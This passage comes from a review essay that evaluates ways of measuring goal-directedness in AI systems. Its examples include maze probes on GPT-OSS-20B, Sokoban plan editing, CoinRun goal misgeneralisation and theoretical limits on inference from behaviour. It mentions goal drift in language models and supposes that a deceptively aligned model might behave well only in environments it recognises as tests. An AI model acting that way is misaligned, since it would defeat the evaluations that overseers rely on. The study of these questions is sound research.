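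If the attraction is real, the model may have a second goal of collecting keys. That goal would be weak, since the model ignored the useless key in 83% of runs. If we treat the choice between the two paths as a single decision, MEG for collecting the key is only about 0.06 out of a possible 0.69. Arghal and colleagues instead suspect a learned association. Keys usually mean progress in games, and the instruction to take the shortest path may not always override that association.

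The prompt may also have confused the model. The only one the researchers print for the experiments with keys explains keys and doors at length and stresses that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door. After such a prompt, the model may try to find a use for any key in the grid. And when the key lies on one of two equally short paths, collecting it doesn't lengthen the route.

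Further experiments could distinguish these explanations. If the model has the goal of getting a key, it should make longer detours to reach one and stop pursuing keys once it has one. If the attraction comes from an association, it should weaken when the prompt calls the same object a pebble. If it comes from confusion, telling the model that this maze has no doors should be enough to remove the attraction.

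### Reading a map from the activations

A model that takes a wrong turn may be pursuing the goal with a mistaken idea of where things are. To test this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to recover the maze layout as the model represents it. They recorded activations at three formatting tokens just before the model starts to reason, and at three tokens between its reasoning and its answer. A probe used these activations and a square's coordinates to classify the square as the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding outside a smaller maze. They repeated this for every square to produce what they call a *cognitive map*.

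One type of probe was linear, which means that it scores each class by a weighted sum of its inputs. The other was a small neural network with a hidden layer. The neural probe classified between 69% and 75% of squares correctly before reasoning, depending on the size of the maze, and the linear probe between 20% and 39%, according to the poster that Arghal and colleagues presented. (For 11 × 11 mazes the paper gives slightly different figures, 75.7% and 39.1%, where the poster has 74.7% and 31.6%.)

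The researchers' linear probe could not have produced a maze from any activations, which undermines their reading of the gap as a sign that the model encodes the maze non-linearly. For a given set of activations, a linear classifier divides the grid into at most one region per class, with straight borders and no holes or dents, so it cannot produce a ring of walls around an open room. A fairer test would train a separate linear probe for each square, using only the activations. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three models, including GPT-OSS-20B, in similar but smaller mazes and found that linear probes could recover the visible part of the map very accurately.

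The neural probe's overall accuracy is also hard to interpret, because some squares are easy to label. The outer walls of a 7 × 7 maze make up 24 of its 49 squares, and a probe can learn where they are from the coordinates alone. The results for the agent's and goal's squares are more informative. The neural probe recognised the goal's square in 83–99% of cases and the agent's in 72–100%, but it also gave these labels to many other squares. In the largest mazes, only 7% of the squares it labelled as the goal were correct, which implies about twelve such squares per maze.

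Arghal and colleagues infer that the model represents positions only coarsely. Some of this imprecision probably comes from the probe, because they trained it on a balanced set in which goals were as common as walls, which encourages it to predict too many goals. Taking only the most likely square avoids this problem. That square was correct about 80% of the time in the smallest mazes and at most 40% of the time in the largest, where it was still less than two steps from the correct square on average.

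After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts what the model's activations encode from its surroundings to its next move. But the model may never have needed to keep a map at those tokens, since it can attend to the maze and its own reasoning whenever it produces a new token.

### Do the moves fit the map?

For each step, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on the map they had decoded from the model before it reasoned. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were wrong in the true maze, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues attribute a substantial fraction of the model's failures to inaccurate internal representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

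The opposite cases, in which a move was right in the true maze but wrong on the decoded map, make this less convincing. In 7 × 7 mazes, 2.7% of moves were wrong in the true maze, and 48.3% of those were right on the decoded map, or about 1.3% of all moves. But 9.9% of moves were wrong on the decoded map, and 86.6% of those were right in the true maze, or 8.6% of all moves. In 15 × 15 mazes the two shares of all moves are almost equal, at 12.8% and 13.1%. The true maze predicts the model's moves much better than the decoded map in small mazes and about equally well in large ones. An accurate copy of what the model believed should predict its moves better than the true maze wherever the two differ, so many of the decoded map's errors probably come from the probe.

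Some wrong moves will also look optimal on a wrong map by chance, especially in open areas, where two of the four moves are often optimal. The researchers could have measured this effect by adding random errors of the same size to the true maze and counting how many of the model's mistakes then looked optimal. They also tried maps that used the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions for the agent and the goal, and more of the model's moves were optimal on these maps than on the true maze. But adding positions makes more moves count as optimal, so the fit would have improved even if the extra positions were random.

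### Decoding a plan

Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder predicted all ten at once, so that it couldn't build a plausible route from its own earlier predictions. The best version predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the model's reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it. Using the activations from before reasoning, it got the first five moves all correct 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guesses.

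But random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. Routes through a maze often go straight for several squares, so a program that always guessed the same common route would do much better than 0.1%. Comparing the decoder with one given only the positions of the agent and the goal would be more informative.

By the end of the model's reasoning, its choice of move is usually almost certain, yet the decoder identifies that move only 66.5% of the time. So a model may well contain information that a probe fails to find.

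### Information that a model does not use

Researchers train a probe separately from the model, so its accuracy measures only a correlation between the activations and some property, not whether the model uses that property (Belinkov, *Probing Classifiers*, 2021). The prompt contains the whole maze, so we should expect the activations just after it to contain some trace of the layout. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that some of what a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never access it.

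Some of a non-linear probe's accuracy may also reflect the probe rather than the model. Belinkov describes a control in which researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. Non-linear probes often do well on these too, by memorising them. Arghal and colleagues rely on a non-linear probe for their maps but report no such control.

Luo and colleagues found cases in which a model apparently had the right information but did not act on it. In their 5 × 5 mazes, the model can see only the squares next to it, and its prompt lists what it has seen so far. They trained a linear probe to estimate how far from the goal each move would leave the model, given the part of the map the model had seen. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's estimates identified the best move in almost every state. In 37.5% of states, the probe was right but the model chose a worse move, and in only 0.2% were both wrong.

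Arghal and colleagues explain many of the model's mistakes as sensible moves based on a wrong map. Luo and colleagues' result suggests instead that the model often represents which move is better but makes the other one. This looks more like a failure to pursue the goal, and it resembles the unused ability that GD measures. The model is given different information in the two studies, so each explanation may be right in its own setting. Alternatively, the probe may be combining facts that the model never combines, though a linear probe has little capacity to do this.

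An overlapping team, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), later tested GPT-OSS-20B in a single 9 × 9 maze with a key and a door. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, they estimated the model's preferences from its moves, then used them to calculate how much value it lost by not taking the best move given its decoded beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, while the probe's accuracy at locating the agent fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. So the model acted more consistently with its decoded beliefs after reasoning, though those beliefs had become vaguer. The loss figures are somewhat uncertain because the estimated preferences predicted only 45.2% of new moves after reasoning. In three examples, the model correctly reported a wall in front of it but still walked into it.

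### Changing the activations

If a model's actions depend on a representation, changing the representation should change those actions. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of 7 × 7 mazes that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and had no best move in common. They then copied activations from a run in one maze into a run in the other, a method called activation patching. Copying the activations of a single layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 attempts.

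Copying all the layers at once did change the model's answer, but only at the tokens that describe the maze or at the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the maze's tokens is close to showing the model a different maze, so the change does not identify which representation the model acts on. The researchers did not edit the decoded map or plan directly, and they describe the causal link as an open challenge.

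Okcu and colleagues found that they could change the model's move much more easily by editing its written reasoning than by altering its activations. When they added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, it switched to that move every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7. Even when that probability was above 0.95, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move only 9.6% of the time. Adding a direction associated with a particular move to the model's activations produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of the same size.

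Luo and colleagues had little success pushing activations in the direction their probe used to read a move's value. They did better after learning how activations normally change when move values change, and then imposing that change. With this method, a small model from the Qwen family reached the goal in 30 of 100 mazes, up from 14. GPT-OSS-20B went from 58 to 64, which could be chance. The best direction for reading information with a probe is therefore not necessarily the one that affects behaviour.

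### A Sokoban player with editable plans

Researchers have had much more success with a smaller network trained by reinforcement learning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The network has no built-in model of the game's rules and no built-in planning procedure. Bush and colleagues count it as planning only if it forms plans and evaluates their consequences, and those plans influence its actions.

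Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. These probes were far more accurate than probes given only the board, a kind of baseline that the maze study lacked. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. The decoded plans improved when the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps.

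They then edited the plans in levels designed to have a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and changed the activations for the long route's first square by adding a vector that pointed along that route. They counted an edit as successful only if the player then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

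| Layer edited | Player walks the long way | With random vectors | Player pushes a box the long way | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with the random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the trained vectors did better in every case. This is much stronger evidence than decoding alone, because the same vectors that predict the plan also change it in the expected way. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the mechanism in a network that plays the same game. It found channels that store the future pushes in each direction, and connections that extend these plans square by square. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it, erasing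 its last few steps and letting an alternative emerge.

The Sokoban network is easier to edit because its internal state has the same layout as the board, with a set of activations for every square. This let Bush and colleagues change the plan one square at a time, and they repeated the edits as the player moved. A language model stores copies of the relevant information at many tokens and layers, so editing one copy may leave the others unchanged. Failed edits in the maze are therefore weak evidence that the model does not use its map.

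Even in Sokoban, the player still got every box onto a target after a successful edit, though by a longer route. This is good evidence that the player can pursue the same outcome by different means, but Bush and colleagues did not find or alter whatever makes it push boxes onto targets. A direct test would be to edit the network so that it treats an empty square as a target, and see whether it plans a route there and pushes a box onto it.

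## How far behaviour can reveal a goal

Moving a target in the environment is much easier than editing what a network treats as its target, and it can show that observers were wrong about a trained agent's goal. The standard example is CoinRun, the video game that Ward and colleagues used to illustrate their test for intentions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the original experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

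### A coin that was always on the right

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a game in which the player starts at the left-hand end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for reaching a coin, which ends the level. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, they still dealt competently with enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

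In the training levels, every outcome had the same value under "get the coin" as under "reach the right-hand end", so MEG would have been the same for both goals, whatever the agent did. A Bayesian observer who started with even odds between the two goals would still have had even odds after 100,000 levels. The observer would learn more from a single level with the coin elsewhere. Suppose an agent that wants the coin collects it 95% of the time in such a level, while one that just runs right bumps into it 20% of the time. If the agent missed the coin once, the odds would become 16 to 1 in favour of running right.

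When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent collected coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about rewards on those levels.

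"Run right" is also only a hypothesis. The original agents might have been heading for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the player could walk through. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going through. This rules out the wall as a stopping place, but the behaviour is still consistent with goals other than running right.

It is also unclear whether running right is a goal at all, because a reactive rule such as "keep right and jump over whatever is in the way" might predict the CoinRun agents' behaviour just as well. Langosco and colleagues use the test from *Agents and Devices* in their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation. An agent meets the definition if it earns little reward in the new environment while its behaviour remains more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. They checked this definition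 on scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid. A direct path to the goal's old position had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture, so it counted as goal-directed. A random path scored 72 and 69, so it did not. They did not compute the mixtures for CoinRun, and they say this quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

### Two nearly identical policies

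An agent's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for getting a coin can drop sharply when someone moves the coin, even though the agent's policy stays the same. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that two almost identical policies can have arbitrarily different scores if they lead to different parts of the environment.

Suppose a maze has two wings with ten forks each, and every fork has an equally good piece of cheese on one side. Two mice follow the same policy except at the entrance, where one goes into the left wing and the other into the right. Under this policy, a mouse always turns towards the cheese in the left wing and turns at random in the right wing. The first mouse has a MEG of $10 \log 2$, or about 6.9, and the second has a MEG of zero. Each score is correct for the behaviour it covers, but we can't learn much about the policy as a whole from either.

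For future work, MacDermott and colleagues propose interventions that might separate true goals from spurious ones. A spurious goal, like getting the coin, fits the system's behaviour only because it happened to coincide with the true goal. Under these interventions, the true goal would still predict the behaviour and the spurious one would not.

### What a perfect record leaves open

Even an unlimited record from one environment may not be enough to predict behaviour in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this under assumptions that are generous to the observer:

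1. The system has a *world model*, meaning a causal model of what its decisions lead to, and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model.
2. In the original environment, the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision. Bellot and colleagues call such a system *grounded*.
3. The observer knows the effects of every decision in that environment, including the utility $Y$, which lies between 0 and 1.

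The observer can't see the world model itself. Now suppose that someone changes the environment by fixing one variable at a value $z$. The observer can rule out a decision $d^*$ if some other decision $d$ is better in every world model that fits the record. When the observer knows nothing else about the case, the theorem says that this is possible exactly when, for some $d$,

$$P_d(z)\,\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z] \;>\; P_{d^*}(z)\,\mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y \mid z] + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

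Here $P_d(z)$ is how often the variable already had the value $z$ when the system chose $d$, and $\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z]$ is the average utility in those cases. The record doesn't show what would have happened in the other cases if the variable had been $z$. The left-hand side is calculated as if $d$ would have failed in all of them, and the right-hand side as if $d^*$ would have succeeded in all of them.

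Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Of five equally common kinds of patient, two naturally have a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for both of these, and treatment 0 for only one. The AI will now also treat patients who take a second drug that gives everyone this blood pressure. In one world model that fits the record, treatment 1 would then work for four of the five kinds and treatment 0 for one. In another, treatment 0 would work for four and treatment 1 for two. Across all the models that fit, the expected advantage of treatment 1 could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, and the AI's behaviour so far doesn't show which one it has learned.

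In this example, the inequality compares 0.4 with 0.8, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. If 90% of patients naturally had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, it would compare 0.9 with 0.55, and the observer could be certain that the AI would not choose treatment 0. Records from several environments also narrow the range of possibilities.

Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's beliefs about the original environment may be slightly wrong, the worst case for treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI pursues a proxy for health that is present in at least 90% of healthy patients, the bound is −0.64. If the relationship between the proxy and health is unknown, the bound is −1, which is uninformative. The bound is also uninformative if the AI knows that some part of the environment will change but the change is left unspecified.

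Some of a system's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, however much of it an observer sees. Bellot and colleagues count an AI as intending to be fair if its world model implies that people would do equally well as members of a different group. They prove that any record of behaviour is compatible with this belief, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the AI intends to be unfair.

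These are worst-case results. In CoinRun, the original agents never saw a coin in the middle of a level during training. If $P_d(z)$ is zero for every decision, the inequality becomes $0 > 1$, and the observer cannot rule anything out. The same would be true for the agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% and tested with coins on the left, yet that agent collected them. The theorem covers every world model that fits the record, however strange, but training makes some models much more likely than others. An observer who knows which models are likely can make useful predictions, though without the theorem's guarantee.

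### Can goal-directedness be measured objectively?

Bellot and colleagues assume that the system has a definite utility function. Rajcic and Søgaard question whether there is one to discover. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the tester's modelling framework rather than an objective property of the system. They apply this argument to internal measures as well as behavioural ones.

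Rajcic and Søgaard argue, in part, that goals are underspecified. If we say that a mouse wants cheese, we haven't specified whether it wants cheese tomorrow, or whether it wants cheese with olives but never on its own. The description may also be too coarse, because a tester can always add another condition, such as whether the mouse would still go for the cheese now if it could only eat it later. They see no general way to distinguish a goal with $n$ conditions from one with $n+1$.

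It can also be unclear what counts as satisfying a condition. Cream cheese might do as well as buffalo cheese, and someone could in a sense obtain cheese by acquiring the legal rights to it. These examples are a little contrived for a mouse, but an instruction to an AI system can easily leave such questions open.

With several agents, the right action for one may depend on what the others are thinking. For example, a mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. If the rival is also trying to work out what the mouse thinks, the reasoning has no natural end. People usually stop after two or three levels, and a tester's model also has to stop somewhere. A model that ignores how the agents reason about each other will predict badly, so a score based on it may be misleading.

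Looking inside the system raises other problems. Two systems may pursue the same goal with very different internal mechanisms, so a probe for one may not work on the other. And a system's internals may not contain the whole goal. Rajcic and Søgaard, for example, imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is only aware of looking for something yellow.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained linear and non-linear probes to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both kinds of probe performed at chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

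The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. A network's weights determine how it classifies every input, so if networks trained on the two tasks classify some inputs differently, the weights must contain the difference. In a linear network, a tester could find it by multiplying the layers together. The probes therefore failed to extract information that was there. Rajcic and Søgaard partly acknowledge this when they say that the type of probe may explain the failure. Sorting points into two classes is also a rather weak example of having a goal.

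Their position is more moderate than the title of their paper suggests. They accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. For safety testing, they would prefer to watch systems interact in realistic simulations, though they admit a simulation may become outdated as people use the systems in new ways.

### Patterns that depend on a point of view

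Rajcic and Søgaard rely on Dennett's view that several interpretations of a system can be equally valid. But Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, did not conclude that such interpretations are arbitrary. As Gładziejewski (2025) explains in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Dennett holds that a pattern is real because it allows someone to compress the data. A shorter description can exist even if nobody has thought of it.

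A record of 100 moves, each in one of four directions, takes 200 bits to list. If "heads for the red balloon" correctly predicts all but five moves, then naming the balloon and listing the exceptions takes about 43 bits. An observer who has never considered balloons will miss this pattern, but anyone who checks for it will find it. "Keeps the wall on its left" might also compress the record, say to 78 bits with twelve exceptions. Both patterns would then be real, but the balloon would be the better summary because it takes fewer bits.

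A score can depend on a framework and still be objective. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but two people who agree on that will get the same speed. Likewise, two testers who choose the same environment and target variables will get the same MEG, apart from numerical errors. If they choose different variables, they can test whose predict the system's next moves better. The objection to relying on a framework then becomes mostly a demand that testers report their choices, and Rajcic and Søgaard make that demand themselves.

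Dennett's account does not help us choose between patterns that fit the data equally well. The philosopher of science James McAllister notes that data contain many patterns, so we need a way to tell which ones are evidence of something in the world. Dennett accepts that if two interpretations fitted everything a system did equally well, no deeper fact would decide between them. "Get the coin" and "run right" fitted the training record equally well, but the agents were already disposed to run past a coin in the middle of a level. To apply Dennett's idea to such a case, we have to include what a system would do in situations that haven't happened yet, and the only behavioural way to find out is to create some of them.

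### Changing the environment on purpose

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much an experimenter can learn in this way. They separate two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward function. *Representational unidentifiability* comes from the constant reward and from changes of units, and no experiment can remove it. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two rewards favour the same behaviour in the environments observed so far, as in CoinRun.

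Observing the agent in a second environment adds a second set of Ng and Russell's inequalities, and only rewards that satisfy both sets remain possible. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent that always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. The agent may be rewarded only at $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square $y$ and pass through $y$ whenever that doesn't make the path longer. Moving the walls reveals that $y$ is rewarding. Another arrangement shows that the agent prefers $y$ if $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4 steps away.

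If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, Amin and Singh's method finds the whole reward function, apart from the choice of units:

1. Offer the agent choices between pairs of states. It reveals which state in each pair it prefers, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. If it is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 30%, the state is worth 0.3 on a scale from worst to best.

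A single experiment can offer such choices for many states at once, so the number of experiments needed grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough.

Because real experimenters have less control, Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid, where one square has a reward of 10 and five others have a reward of 1. The best single-maze method they tried had an average maximum error above 5. They also give a procedure for choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) develops the idea of using several tasks so that the inferred reward generalises to new ones.

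Experiments like these are the best answer to the problem in CoinRun and to much of the argument about coarse goals. An extra condition in a goal either changes what the system does in some possible environment or makes no difference to its behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of a rat that may want a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, or the big yellow cheese and a small pink one. These goals differ in only one part but lead to different behaviour. Testers can't check every condition, but they can check the ones that matter for a particular use.

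Several experiments could also show that a system has no stable goal. A constant reward fits any behaviour, but if no other reward fits the system's behaviour in every environment, then no goal about those states explains what it does. Amin and Singh do not use their method for this because they assume that the agent has a fixed reward function and acts optimally for it.

That assumption is the main weakness of the reply. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists the conditions the result requires, including optimal behaviour and perfect generalisation to new environments, and considers them unlikely to hold for language-model agents. A model that gets lost in a new maze could seem to have changed its preferences. A deceptively aligned model might also behave well in every environment it recognises as a test.

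The limit that Bellot and colleagues describe remains even after an observer identifies the reward. Amin and Singh's agent always acts optimally in its actual environment, but the medical AI may have a false belief about what the second drug will change, so an observer who knows the AI's goal exactly may still not know what it will do.

Settings with several agents also remain a problem. Amin and Singh's theory covers one agent in a fixed environment, but a rival that learns from the agent's behaviour makes the environment change. For these settings, the simulations that Rajcic and Søgaard recommend seem more useful than scoring each agent on its own.

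### Inside the CoinRun agent

Internal evidence could in principle distinguish two goals before the agent is tested in an environment where they lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues looked at the critic, the part of their agent that estimates future reward. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. A tester with access to the critic could have begun to doubt that the agent's goal was the coin without running it on any new levels.

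But a tester relying on the critic would also have mispredicted what the agent would do instead. In levels with a permeable wall, the critic's estimates were highest just before the agent passed through the wall. If the actor had been pursuing high estimates, it would have stopped there or gone back, but it always kept going. The two parts of the network had learned different proxies, so a tester who finds something like a goal inside a system still needs an editing experiment like the one Bush and colleagues ran on the Sokoban player.

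Evidence from a system's internals addresses the limit that a hidden world model places on behavioural tests, because a tester who could read the model would not have to guess it from behaviour. It also partly answers the objection that different systems implement goals differently, since researchers can study each system separately, although they may have to train new probes each time.

Looking inside a system doesn't answer the objection that part of its goal may lie outside it, but behaviour may do better. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that closely resembles Rajcic and Søgaard's mouse. In training, it was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of runs, excluding those in which it had to pass through the line to get there. The training hadn't settled whether colour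 or shape mattered, and the researchers found out by offering one object with the original line's colour and another with its shape.

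## What the tests share, and whether they make the concept answerable to evidence

All these measures compare a system's behaviour with a reference. For the agent-or-device test the reference is a reactive rule, for MEG it is random choice, and for GD it is what the system would achieve if it fully used its capabilities. The tester also has to supply something for each measure, usually a goal or a list of possible goals.

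| Measure | What it returns | What the tester needs | Goal supposed in advance? | Tested on | Who built that system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or device | Probability that the system is an agent | A record of moves and a map | A list of candidates | Hand-steered paths in a maze | The researchers |
| Causal discovery | Diagram of decisions and utilities | Control over every mechanism | No, but the variables must include the utility | Examples worked out on paper | The researchers |
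| Test for intentions | Yes or no for each outcome | A way to guarantee the outcome | A candidate outcome | CoinRun agents, GPT-4 | Other researchers, OpenAI |
| MEG | Predictive gain over chance | The policy or records of it, and an environment to run | A utility function or target variables | Computed policies on a 40-square grid | The researchers |
| Random-reward ratio | Odds that a policy came from optimising a reward | The policy or a network's activations | Only a way to draw random rewards | Toy environments, taxi policies, fine-tuned language models | Mostly the researchers |
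| GD | Share of capability used | Scores on a task and its subtasks | Yes, from the prompt | Eight language models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| Goal drift | Change from a baseline run | Records of long runs | Yes, from the prompt | Four language models, later some newer ones | AI companies |
| Error-incoherence | Share of error that varies between runs | Repeated runs and correct answers | Yes, the correct answer | Language models, small networks | AI companies, the researchers |
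| Maze probes | Accuracy and a decoded map | Activations as well as moves | Yes, from the prompt | GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI |

Researchers have tested the measures that could in principle find an unknown goal almost entirely on systems they built themselves. When they moved on to models from AI companies, they took the goal from the prompt or from an answer key. This made the work feasible because they didn't have to search through possible goals. As a result, nobody has yet used a formula to identify a goal in a commercial model that the testers had not already thought of. Even with the maze model, researchers discovered its attraction to useless keys only because they had put keys in the maze.

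### One mouse, four answers

The choice of measure matters even for a simple system. Suppose a mouse starts between two doors. There is cheese behind one of them, and the smell comes from that door. In ten trials, the cheese is on the left five times and on the right five times, and the mouse chooses the correct door four times on each side. It gets +1 for finding the cheese and −1 for missing it.

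MEG is 0.19 per choice out of a possible 0.69, as for the earlier mouse with the same success rate.

The mouse's GD depends on how well it can smell the cheese. The mouse earns an average of 0.6, and a random mouse would earn 0. If this mouse can always tell where the cheese is, it could earn 1, so its GD is 0.6. If its sense of smell is right only 80% of the time, the most it can average is 0.6, so its GD is 1. The ten trials don't show which is true, so the tester has to measure the mouse's sense of smell separately.

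For the agent-or-device test, suppose the only candidate goal is the cheese, and a device can respond to which side the smell comes from. The device mixture learns a separate habit for each side. It gives four moves one way and one the other a probability of 1/30, so the whole record has a probability of 1/900. The planner has a single unknown error rate for both sides and gives the record a probability of 1/495. The posterior probability of an agent is therefore

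$$\frac{1/495}{1/495 + 1/900} = \frac{20}{31}$$

or about 65%. After only one trial it would have been exactly 1/2, because both mixtures give the first move a probability of 1/2. After a hundred trials with the same success rate on each side, it would be about 84%.

Causal discovery can't yet determine whether the mouse is an agent. The cheese has been changing sides, but the mouse could smell where it was, so these changes only gave it different observations. To test the mouse's decision rule, someone has to put the cheese behind the door that doesn't smell of it and give the mouse enough rounds to learn where the cheese is. The mouse is an agent by this definition if it starts choosing that door, and not if it keeps following the smell. Its first ten trials would look the same in both cases.

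These answers are compatible because they concern different things: how well the goal predicts each choice, how much of its ability the mouse leaves unused, how confident an observer should be, and what the mouse would do if its choices had different results. So the claim that the mouse is goal-directed is incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

These measures give different rankings even for other mice in the same ten trials. Measures of different things can rank systems in the same order, as height and weight roughly do, but these don't.

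| Correct choices, left and right | MEG per choice | GD with a perfect nose | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 and 5 of 5 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 4 of 5 and 4 of 5 | 0.19 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 3 of 5 and 5 of 5 | 0.19 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 3 of 5 and 2 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 5 of 5 and 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

MEG and GD agree here because every mouse has the same nose, so only the reward distinguishes one mouse from another. The agent-or-device test rates a mouse that does no better than chance above one that finds the cheese eight times out of ten, because the planner's error rate can be anything from 0 to 1. A mouse that chooses at random therefore counts as a very clumsy planner, and one error rate describes its behaviour more simply than two separate habits do. More data would make this worse. If a mouse found the cheese in exactly half of a hundred trials, evenly on both sides,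 the posterior probability that it is an agent would be about 80%.

As with the triangle that moved at random, the solution is to include random choice as a third hypothesis. This correction comes from comparing two measures on the same case, which is easy to do with an imaginary mouse. Doing it with a trained network would be much more informative.

### How the measures fare on the four questions

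Researchers have applied GD, goal drift, error-incoherence and the maze probes to models that the designers did not build to suit the tests. They have done the same with the test for intentions, although the evidence for GPT-4 is a handful of printed exchanges. Xu and Rivera's work is a partial case, since they fine-tuned copies of a model from Meta. The agent-or-device test, causal discovery and MEG have not yet been tried on such models. Even for GD the independence is limited, because researchers from Google DeepMind helped build the blocks environment and three of the eight models came from their company.

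Few of the early results could have contradicted what the researchers expected, because they had picked clear cases or worked out the answers by hand. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved what random and uniquely optimal policies would score, so testing those policies could only have exposed a bug in the program. The scores of policies in between could still have surprised them, and the low true-reward score of a policy that acts greedily nine times out of ten arguably should have surprised them.

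The later studies ran tests that their measures could more easily have failed. For example, every model might have had a GD of 1, or GD might have ranked the models in the same order as their performance. Xu and Rivera's classifiers did fail two of the pair's own checks, one on added search and one on taxis stuck in loops. Readers have more reason to trust a method's successes when a paper also reports failures like these.

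The evidence is weakest on whether the measures agree. MEG for a known goal and error-incoherence on a single pass-or-fail test both depend only on the system's performance, so neither can separate goal-directedness from ability. GD agreed with two simpler signs of persistence for most models, but those tests, like GD's, involved measuring or stacking blocks.

Nobody seems to have designed a study to compare measures from different groups on the same trained systems. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku happen to have been given both the GD tests and the original goal-drift test. But two rankings of two models can only be identical or reversed, so this overlap is almost no evidence of whether the rankings agree in general.

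The clearest evidence on whether the tests predict new behaviour is negative. Low drift scores in the original trading task did not predict that some newer models would continue another model's drift. In CoinRun, a high MEG for getting the coin would have predicted the agent's behaviour equally poorly once someone moved the coin.

The Sokoban experiments produced the best forecasts, but those forecasts relied on the network's plan rather than its goal. GD was fairly consistent across its four tasks, which is encouraging. The evidence would be more convincing if a model's GD score on tasks with blocks predicted how thoroughly it would check a spreadsheet, after controlling for how well it checks spreadsheets when that is its only task.

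### Counterexamples and data

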